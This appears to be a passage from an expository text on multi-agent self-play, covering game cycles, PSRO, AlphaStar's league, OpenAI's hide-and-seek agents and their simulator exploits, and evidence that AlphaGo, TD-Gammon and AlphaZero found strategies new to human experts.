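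Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist. Their proof uses hypothetical Go programs that identify themselves to each other by number, through a code in their opening moves. Each program then looks up in a table which of the two should win, and the other throws the game. Such programs can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits while each can still win or lose, which gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In noughts and crosses, the same argument gives only 47. Nobody would play like this on purpose, and the researchers accept that the proof doesn't establish the shape of the top.

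They tested this on nine real games. Noughts and crosses alone has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies, so they worked with samples. For most games they made about 1,000 players out of standard search programs, varied how far each looked ahead, included some that tried to lose, and recorded the result of every pairing. They then computed an equilibrium over all the players, set aside the players it used as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. The layers were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends, as the spinning-top shape predicts. Some games that theorists invented for study did not show this pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide an army among several battlefields, the layers kept growing as strength increased.

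The evidence is suggestive, but the samples represented the real games only on a small scale. The Go board, for instance, was 3×3. The narrowing at the top may also be partly due to the sampling, because search programs that look far ahead tend to agree on the best move.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how much variety an agent needs. They started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups went in circles. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, the group reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. This would explain why AlphaZero managed without a large group of opponents, since its search put it at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles.

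### Building up a pool of opponents

Lanctot and colleagues turned the need for variety into a general recipe, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO):

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually random play.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a *meta-strategy*, which is a set of probabilities for drawing opponents from the pool. One option is an equilibrium of the table.
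4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2.

In the notation of *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), slightly simplified, step 4 looks for

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\sigma}\left[u(\pi,\pi')\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the meta-strategy and $u(\pi,\pi')$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ against $\pi'$. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that contains only rock leads to paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is one third each, no reply beats it, and the process stops.

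The outcome depends on the meta-strategy. If it puts all its weight on the newest finished policy, the agent goes in circles again, as in rock-paper-scissors. If it weights all finished policies equally, the result is fictitious play. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats fictitious self-play, PSRO and the league training described below as one family of methods.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training opponents on Colonel Blotto and a smoother version of it. Weighting opponents equally did about as well as using equilibrium weights, and both did far better than plain self-play. A variant that trained each agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses did best, because it kept the pool of agents more varied.

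With exact best replies, PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, though it may have to add every strategy to the pool first. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, so a policy that beats the pool may still exist even if training fails to find one. The computation required also grows quickly. With ten policies per player, the payoff table has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five, and each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game.

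Much of the recent work is about these computational demands, including *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026). Other work, including *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), uses language models to write policies as programs that people can read.

### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of varied opponents was in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing little of what the other is doing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

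AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and this alone put it above 84% of human players. The later self-play training penalized it for straying too far from this human-trained policy and sometimes rewarded it for following a human build order. Vinyals and colleagues explain that self-play would struggle without this human guidance, because an agent that has learned to fight on the ground will lose games when it first tries aircraft, so it gives them up long before it can use them well.

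The league had 12 learning agents, which trained for 44 days and left behind almost 900 frozen copies as opponents. They came in three types:

- *Main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones meant to play people. They trained against themselves and past players from the whole league.
- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents. Whenever one succeeded, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the human-trained policy.
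- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They had a 25% chance of a reset each time the league stored a copy.

An exploiter only had to find a weakness in the main agents, not play StarCraft well in general. The main agents then had to fix that weakness.

Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players. The other 15% went to exploiters and to old main agents that they had forgotten how to beat, or to more self-play if there were none. To pick a past player $B$ for agent $A$, the league used a probability proportional to

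$$\left(1-P[A\text{ beats }B]\right)^k,$$

where $k$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take three past players that the agent beats 95%, 70% and 30% of the time. With $k=2$, it would meet them in about 0.4%, 15% and 84% of these games, whereas fictitious play would give each a third. Exploiters that were struggling used $x(1-x)$ instead, where $x$ is the chance of winning. This is the same quantity that peaks for even matches, and it spared them hopeless games.

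Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one pairing of races and no exploiters. The Elo ratings in the table measure strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
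|---|---|---|
| Latest self only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Mostly hard past versions | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest self, half hard past versions | 1540 | about 70% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best mixture and much stronger than fictitious play, which wasted games on opponents that the agent already beat. But the agent trained by plain self-play lost most of its games against at least one earlier version of itself, which its rating alone would not have shown.

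Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. A score for how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Cycles are common in StarCraft, but the main agents had largely escaped them. Among Protoss agents in the full league, about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involved an exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone.

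Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. In the small experiment, an agent trained without it reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Longer training might have helped, but this result gives little support to the claim that self-play needs no human data. DeepMind (2019) also stressed in its announcement that every agent in the league started from supervised learning.

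The final agents reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking therefore doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

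A league can also fail to produce variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) copied AlphaStar's three types of agent but consumed data at only 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated it at 1/73. The agents kept improving over five days of training, but their strategies remained much alike.

### OpenAI Five's simpler mixture

OpenAI used a simpler remedy for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program, OpenAI Five, played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. The older versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent gets so used to playing its latest version that it forgets how to play against other opponents. OpenAI used no exploiters or human replays, but people wrote a detailed reward for things such as collecting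 resources, and scripted some of the program's decisions.

In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, team OG, by two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though this includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, so at least one team won more than once.

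This was a harder test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, and OpenAI Five did well after training against a simple mixture of opponents. But the games and programs differ too much for the comparison to show whether a league is worth using.

### What a rising win rate measures

Suppose each new version of an agent beats the previous one in 75% of games. That is a lead of about 190 Elo points, so ten versions in a row would seem to add 1,900 points, which is more than the gap between an average club chess player and the world champion. But in a purely cyclic game, the agent could keep up this record forever without getting any better, so consistently beating its previous version doesn't prove that an agent is improving.

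A wider set of old versions is a better test, but it can still miss weaknesses they all share. OpenAI tracked its Dota program's progress with 83 reference agents, most of them from the program's own training history. Matches against professionals gave stronger evidence. The program lost to two professional teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions eight months later. When there are no human experts to play against, researchers can train a new agent purely to beat the finished one. If the new agent succeeds, it has found a real weakness, but failure doesn't rule one out, since the weakness may be hard to find.

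Varied opponents can stop an agent from going in circles, but they don't remove the limit on how much it can improve. In a two-player zero-sum game, they lead at best to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. For self-play to make agents more intelligent "without bound", as Sutskever put it in a 2017 email, there would always have to be something new to learn from the game.

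## How competing agents found strategies their designers did not expect

Rivals can give each other new things to learn, because whenever one player improves, the others face a harder problem. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate this with a solitaire version of Go. The player puts black stones on an empty 19×19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after every black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

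### Opponents that set each other tasks

Leibo and colleagues use the term *autocurriculum* for a sequence of tasks that learners create for one another by adapting to each other, without anyone having to plan it. For example, when burglars learn to pick a common lock, locksmiths have to design a better one, which the burglars then have to learn to pick.

An autocurriculum also makes agents try new things, even without added randomness. An agent that always does what currently seems best will keep changing its behaviour, because its opponent keeps learning to counter what worked before. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

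"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" presents interaction among agents as a possible answer to the "problem problem". More capable agents need more varied training environments, and building these by hand is about as laborious as designing video games. Evolution had no designer, but each species changed the conditions for others. Early photosynthesizers, for example, released most of the oxygen that later organisms came to depend on.

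Leibo and colleagues accept that competition may not always produce new strategies, because rivals may keep setting each other the same few tasks, as in rock-paper-scissors. Other animals have rivals too, but only humans have kept building on earlier inventions, which the researchers attribute to our unusually long cultural memory.

Some earlier OpenAI experiments had shown the effect in simulated bodies. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained agents in four contests, including a penalty shoot-out and the sumo wrestling that Sutskever later showed at MIT. The agents learned feints and dodges that nobody had rewarded. One kicker darted left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. One wrestler charged, and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring.

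A humanoid that can't stand will almost never win by accident, so for the first 10–15% of training Bansal and colleagues also rewarded basics such as standing up and moving forward. They tested the wrestler's balance in simulated wind. In the weakest wind it stayed upright for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95 steps.

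*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) extended the idea to simulated football, where teammates learned to cooperate because they were competing with another team.

### The rules of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three agents into a simulated arena. The arena contained three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps, and the layout of its walls and rooms changed from game to game. Agents could move around, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see other agents and objects only if they were in front of it and nothing blocked its view.

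A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider got +1 if the seekers could see none of the hiders, and −1 if they could see any. The seekers got the opposite. If two hiders stayed out of sight for 100 steps and a seeker then kept one of them in sight for the other 44, both hiders would end with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56. The only other scoring rule was a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area.

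The hide-and-seek agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. Moving a box increased an agent's reward only if it changed who could see whom. In earlier work on tool use, researchers had rewarded agents for handling the tools.

### Six stages

The agents went through six stages. Baker and colleagues give the timing of the first five, and the figure for the sixth comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

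| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2. Forts | Hiders move boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
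| 5. Box surfing | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it from the ramp and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes too before building their fort | 458 million |

Each strategy changed the other team's task. While the hiders only ran, the seekers had no use for a ramp. Once the hiders had forts, chasing no longer worked, and the seekers needed a ramp to get in. The agents also built on what they had learned instead of cycling through the same strategies, since at stage six the hiders still locked the ramps as well as the boxes.

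Hiders divided the work, and often each brought its own box to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Surf defence only partly worked. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered the strategy.

Baker and colleagues had believed ramp defence would be the last stage, and "were surprised to find that yet two more qualitatively new strategies emerged". The agents played about 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing, roughly two and a half times as many as in all the earlier stages together. Anyone who had stopped training after 300 million games would have concluded that the agents had found every strategy in hide-and-seek. A long period of self-play without new strategies is therefore weak evidence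 that none remain to be found.

### Which surprises were bugs

When OpenAI announced its hide-and-seek experiment, it said that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported." Most of the strategies, those in the first four stages, did not surprise the team, according to Quanta Magazine. The agents' use of forts and ramps is still impressive because they received no reward for building or climbing, but designers who put boxes and ramps into a game of hide-and-seek can guess how they might be used.

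Box surfing did surprise them. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told Quanta Magazine. It worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If it stood on a box and held on to it, pushing itself forward moved the box too. A person standing on a crate can't do this. Of the three kinds of surprise, this is therefore an exploit of a flawed simulator, even though the seekers had to combine several steps to make it work.

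Locking the boxes was a legal use of the lock, so it counts as an unforeseen strategy within the rules. But it was useful only because seekers could surf. Both unexpected stages therefore resulted from one oddity in how the designers had programmed movement. If the designers had noticed and removed it, the agents might well have stopped at ramp defence, as the team had expected.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes other exploits. An early version of the arena had no outer boundary, so hiders always won by grabbing a movable wall and backing away behind it for ever. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Later, hiders learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall. The collection lists these exploits as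 weaknesses of the environment, separately from AlphaGo's new moves in Go.

A variant of the game gives a better example of a surprising strategy that didn't rely on faulty physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of an arena and rewarded the seekers for collecting it and the hiders for preventing this. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The researchers call this "completely surprising to us", though the rules allowed it and it would work with real boxes.

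### What the later stages depended on

The number of stages depended heavily on technical settings such as batch size. Each update of the network normally used a batch of 64,000 ten-step pieces of experience. In a test of different batch sizes, agents with this setting took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach ramp defence (somewhat more than the rounded figure in the table). With half that batch size, they needed only slightly more games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, OpenAI reports, they never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed. Bansal and colleagues had also used very large batches, because large batches make the updates less noisy and help agents explore.

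To help the agents learn, Baker and colleagues also trained a second network to forecast each agent's reward. They used this network only during training and gave it information about the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agent. When they restricted it to what the agent could see, the same amount of computing took the agents no further than using ramps.

The number of stages also depended on how varied the arena was. All six still appeared with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as the walls and starting positions changed from game to game. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, games with up to three agents a side stopped at four stages. One-against-one games without walls stopped at two, with the hiders just running away using a box as a shield.

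The two teams had the same opposed goals in every version, so competition alone did not produce the six stages. The stages also required rooms, walls and objects that people had put in the environment, and a program to rearrange them.

The details of the arena also affected which solution the agents found. In a simpler arena with one fixed room, agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders pulled the ramp inside the room and then blocked the doors.

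### Comparison with curiosity

Competition isn't the only way to get agents to explore without rewarding particular skills. Researchers can instead reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, a method they call *intrinsic motivation*. In the version that Baker and colleagues mainly used, an agent that reaches a situation $S$ gets a reward of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}},$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of times it has been there. The first visit pays 0.1 and the hundredth pays 0.01.

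When $N(S)$ counted only the positions of boxes, the agent learned to move around and push boxes. When it also counted their rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved much less and hardly touched the boxes, because there were so many possible situations that almost any of them was new. Competing agents don't have this problem, because an unfamiliar arrangement of boxes benefits them only if it helps them hide or seek.

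This is good evidence that competition can direct exploration towards skills that people recognize. But the skills are recognizable partly because a simulator stocked with ramps and boxes gives agents little else to discover.

### Five tests outside the game

To find out whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything reusable, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with others trained by the curiosity method and others with no previous training. All the agents practised four of the tasks. For the fifth, which involved counting, the researchers left each agent's network unchanged and trained only a small addition that read the answer from the network's memory.

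| Test | Task | Result of the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
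| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to reach it |

The hide-and-seek agents did better than both other groups on three of the five tests, by small margins. The most damaging result is for shelter construction, where the agents had no advantage in building a shelter around something else, even though they had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters for themselves.

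Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return task, which requires memory and navigation, the agents improved with every stage, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. On the two building tasks, performance had little connection to stage, and agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest. Agents were best at counting at the first stage and then got worse.

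The researchers suspect that the agents' skills are "entangled", so that the ability to move a box precisely is hard to separate from the situations in which hiders use it. On this view, the gains came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the arena, while the other tests required it to reuse skills. The researchers did not test this explanation. But the results show why the number of stages is a poor measure of general ability, since agents went from running away to defending themselves against box surfers without getting measurably better at building specified structures.

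The trained agents coped with small changes to hide-and-seek. They had never played with more than three hiders or two ramps, but their performance declined only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps.

### Open-ended growth in a bounded game

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to "open-ended growth in complexity" if the environment is complex enough. But they acknowledge that the strategies available in their own environment are "inherently bounded and likely will not surpass the six modes presented as is". They use the same phrase, "inherently bounded", in their introduction to criticize ordinary single-agent training, where an agent has little left to learn once it has solved its task. Agents playing hide-and-seek also reach that point, though only after several hundred million more games.

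The designers had already been wrong once about which stage would be the last, so a seventh is conceivable, especially since small teams of hiders never fully solved the problem of surfing. But one more stage would not make the growth open-ended, because with two ramps and at most nine boxes, agents have a limited number of ways to affect who sees whom.

The researchers say the simulator is easy to extend, and they published the code for this purpose. But someone then has to decide what to add, which brings back the "problem problem" that autocurricula were supposed to solve. The experiment supports the narrower claim that competition can produce several rounds of new tasks in one environment before people have to build another.

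Some outside researchers were less impressed. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods and doubted the result was surprising after Dota and StarCraft. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the experiment, thought the physical setting made a difference, because he found it hard to imagine an agent for Go or Dota starting to solve real-world tasks. The transfer tests only modestly support his argument.

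### The game again, with pretrained agents

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that use a pretrained AI model and so start with broad knowledge of the world. One hider prepares the arena, then one seeker takes over. Both see only computer-generated pictures from their own point of view, and they act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and writes down what it has learned for the agents in the next round to read.

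The hiders built a shelter by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50. In 2019, these strategies took about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison of efficiency. The 2019 agents started from random weights and had to learn what objects do, whereas a pretrained model has already learned what ramps are for. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment, which would make it more likely to try shelters and ramps.

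One seeker jumped from its ramp, fell short of the wall, moved the ramp closer and tried again. In 2019, Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart had asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work was meant to fit agents to one niche or to reproduce the way people and animals deal with unfamiliar situations. The seeker's adjustment is closer to the second, which he had found missing, but in the new experiment much of that ability presumably came from pretraining rather than the contest.

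Chi and colleagues report no box surfing. Their run was very short and their agents move differently, so surfing may have been impossible or too hard to find in the time. But the strategies that reappeared so quickly are ones the OpenAI team had found unsurprising.

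## Whether strategies found by self-play are new to human experts

Box surfing surprised a small team that had only recently designed the game. Go, chess and backgammon are harder tests of novelty because people have studied them for centuries and recorded how strong players play. Even in these games, an expert's surprise is weak evidence, because it is anecdotal and experts are also surprised by blunders. Better evidence would show that strong players did not already use the strategy and that it works.

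### Move 37

The best-known example is move 37 of the second game in AlphaGo's five-game match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it nearer the edge. The commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere because, according to *what was so great about move 37*, he assumed that whoever entered the moves had misclicked. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo's developers also thought the move was an error at first. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but DeepMind quotes him as saying after this move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

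AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It could estimate this because the network that guides its search had first learned to predict the moves in human games. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that the move's estimated value must have been very high to make up for its low probability.

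The one in 10,000 figure does not show that a move is beyond human players. Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* reports that Lee's decisive move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, had the same probability. A low probability also does not show that a move is good. Most legal moves in a Go position are poor, and a network that predicts human play well should give nearly all of them a tiny probability.

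AlphaGo's win in the second game is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo also won the first and third games. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence from KataGo, a stronger program, which would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move. KataGo also learned by self-play, so it might share some of AlphaGo's misjudgments, but it learned from different games.

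In a comment on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, credited Move 37 to the program's freedom from human tradition and teaching. That explanation is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo's early training on human games. The move is evidence that a program can go beyond the human games it started from, but not that it would find such moves without them.

### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered and dropped

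AlphaGo Zero is a better test, because DeepMind gave it no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked which *joseki* it played during training. Joseki are standard sequences of corner moves that professionals have refined over generations and students memorize.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. At ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often contained a weak move. It later discovered five joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use. At 47 hours, the one it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. It later switched to a variation that was previously unknown, according to Silver and colleagues.

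The rediscoveries make it less likely that the new variation is just a quirk of the program, because AlphaGo Zero found the professionals' moves for itself, used them for a while and then replaced them as it got stronger. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, simple chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

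Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different strategy. But a program that only avoided professionals' mistakes would also match their moves less often, so this comparison doesn't show how many of AlphaGo Zero's ideas were new.

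Go players have looked for new ideas in the games that DeepMind published. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* describes a corner position in which people traditionally wedge a stone between two of the opponent's, and notes that AlphaGo Zero never did so in any published game. The site's author found this puzzling and could not tell whether the program had played the wedge early in training and later stopped. The published games are a tiny fraction of the millions it played.

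### How backgammon openings changed

Something similar had happened in backgammon in the 1990s. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always used the 1 for *slotting*, which leaves a single checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope of securing the point next turn. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured *splitting*, which uses the 1 to separate the player's two rearmost checkers. Bill Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and a few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. Tesauro reported that by 1995 slotting with these rolls had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

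The analysis relied on *rollouts*, in which a computer plays out the rest of the game several thousand times after each candidate move, with different dice, and averages the results. Such a check is necessary because unusual play is easy to produce. Pollack and Blair (1998) point out that programs trained by self-play had usually developed "eccentric and brittle strategies" that looked clever but did badly against experts and other programs.

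In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended a different play, and its rollout put the gain at nearly a tenth of a point. That is a lot for one decision, since Robertie estimated that the program's first version lost only 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players.

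However, a rollout can reflect the program's own weaknesses, because the same program plays both sides. In *Opening Rolls*, a newsgroup post from March 1995, Woolsey (1995) warned that a program that plays badly after being hit would underrate slotting, since slotting leads to such positions more often. He combined rollouts from three programs, including TD-Gammon, and reached the more modest conclusion that splitting was clearly better with 4-1 and slightly better with 5-1. The two moves were about equal with 2-1, so experts had apparently abandoned a good opening for that roll.

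Self-play, with some help from Tesauro's hand-designed features, found at least one opening move that was better than the one nearly every expert played.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, and the researchers scored the move by comparing its chance of winning with that of KataGo's best choice.

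The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the records. If the first nine moves had been played before in the same order, but never followed by the same tenth move, the tenth was the novel move. The earlier this move came, the higher the game's novelty score.

The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–2017, when superhuman programs appeared and AlphaGo beat Lee. Novel moves also began to appear earlier in games. This was the opposite of the expected trend, because a growing record of past games makes it harder to play something new.

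The table shows the quality of each kind of move, in points on the researchers' index, relative to familiar moves played before superhuman AI. The figures combine the estimated effects from their regression, which controls for differences between players and between stages of the game.

| Kind of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional who departed from familiar moves usually played a worse one. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60, which almost eliminated the difference. Novel moves remained slightly worse on average, so the study does not show that they are better than familiar ones.

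A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better training in general. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes a natural experiment that helps rule them out. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the gain in quality levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years and was considerably larger among younger players.

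*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers 31,559 games between people from 2016 to 2024 and describes Go programs as ubiquitous in serious study. Few strong players now train without them, so a clean comparison between human and program play will be harder from now on.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The Go study measured only changes in human play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network and then tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

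When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, which they represent by a vector $v$. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and a worse line that it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest vector that scores every position in the chosen line at least as high as its counterpart in the rejected one:

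$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers after $t$ moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps most entries at zero. The all-zero vector meets the condition trivially, so it must be excluded. If the chosen line succeeds by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, disagreed about the best move.

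Most vectors found this way are useless, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept was teachable. For each one, they collected positions that fit the concept and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

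To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns in its responses to each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%. The two filters together would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

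A concept counts as "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, as represented in AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely play it. The researchers acknowledge that the concepts combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways and are hard to name.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it attacked a knight and provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pushed pawn weakened Black's king enough to justify what looks like a wasted move. White could give up the queen several moves later and still stand better, but would have been losing without the pawn move.

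Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
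| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had made no difference, and each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least eight rising would have been about 5%.

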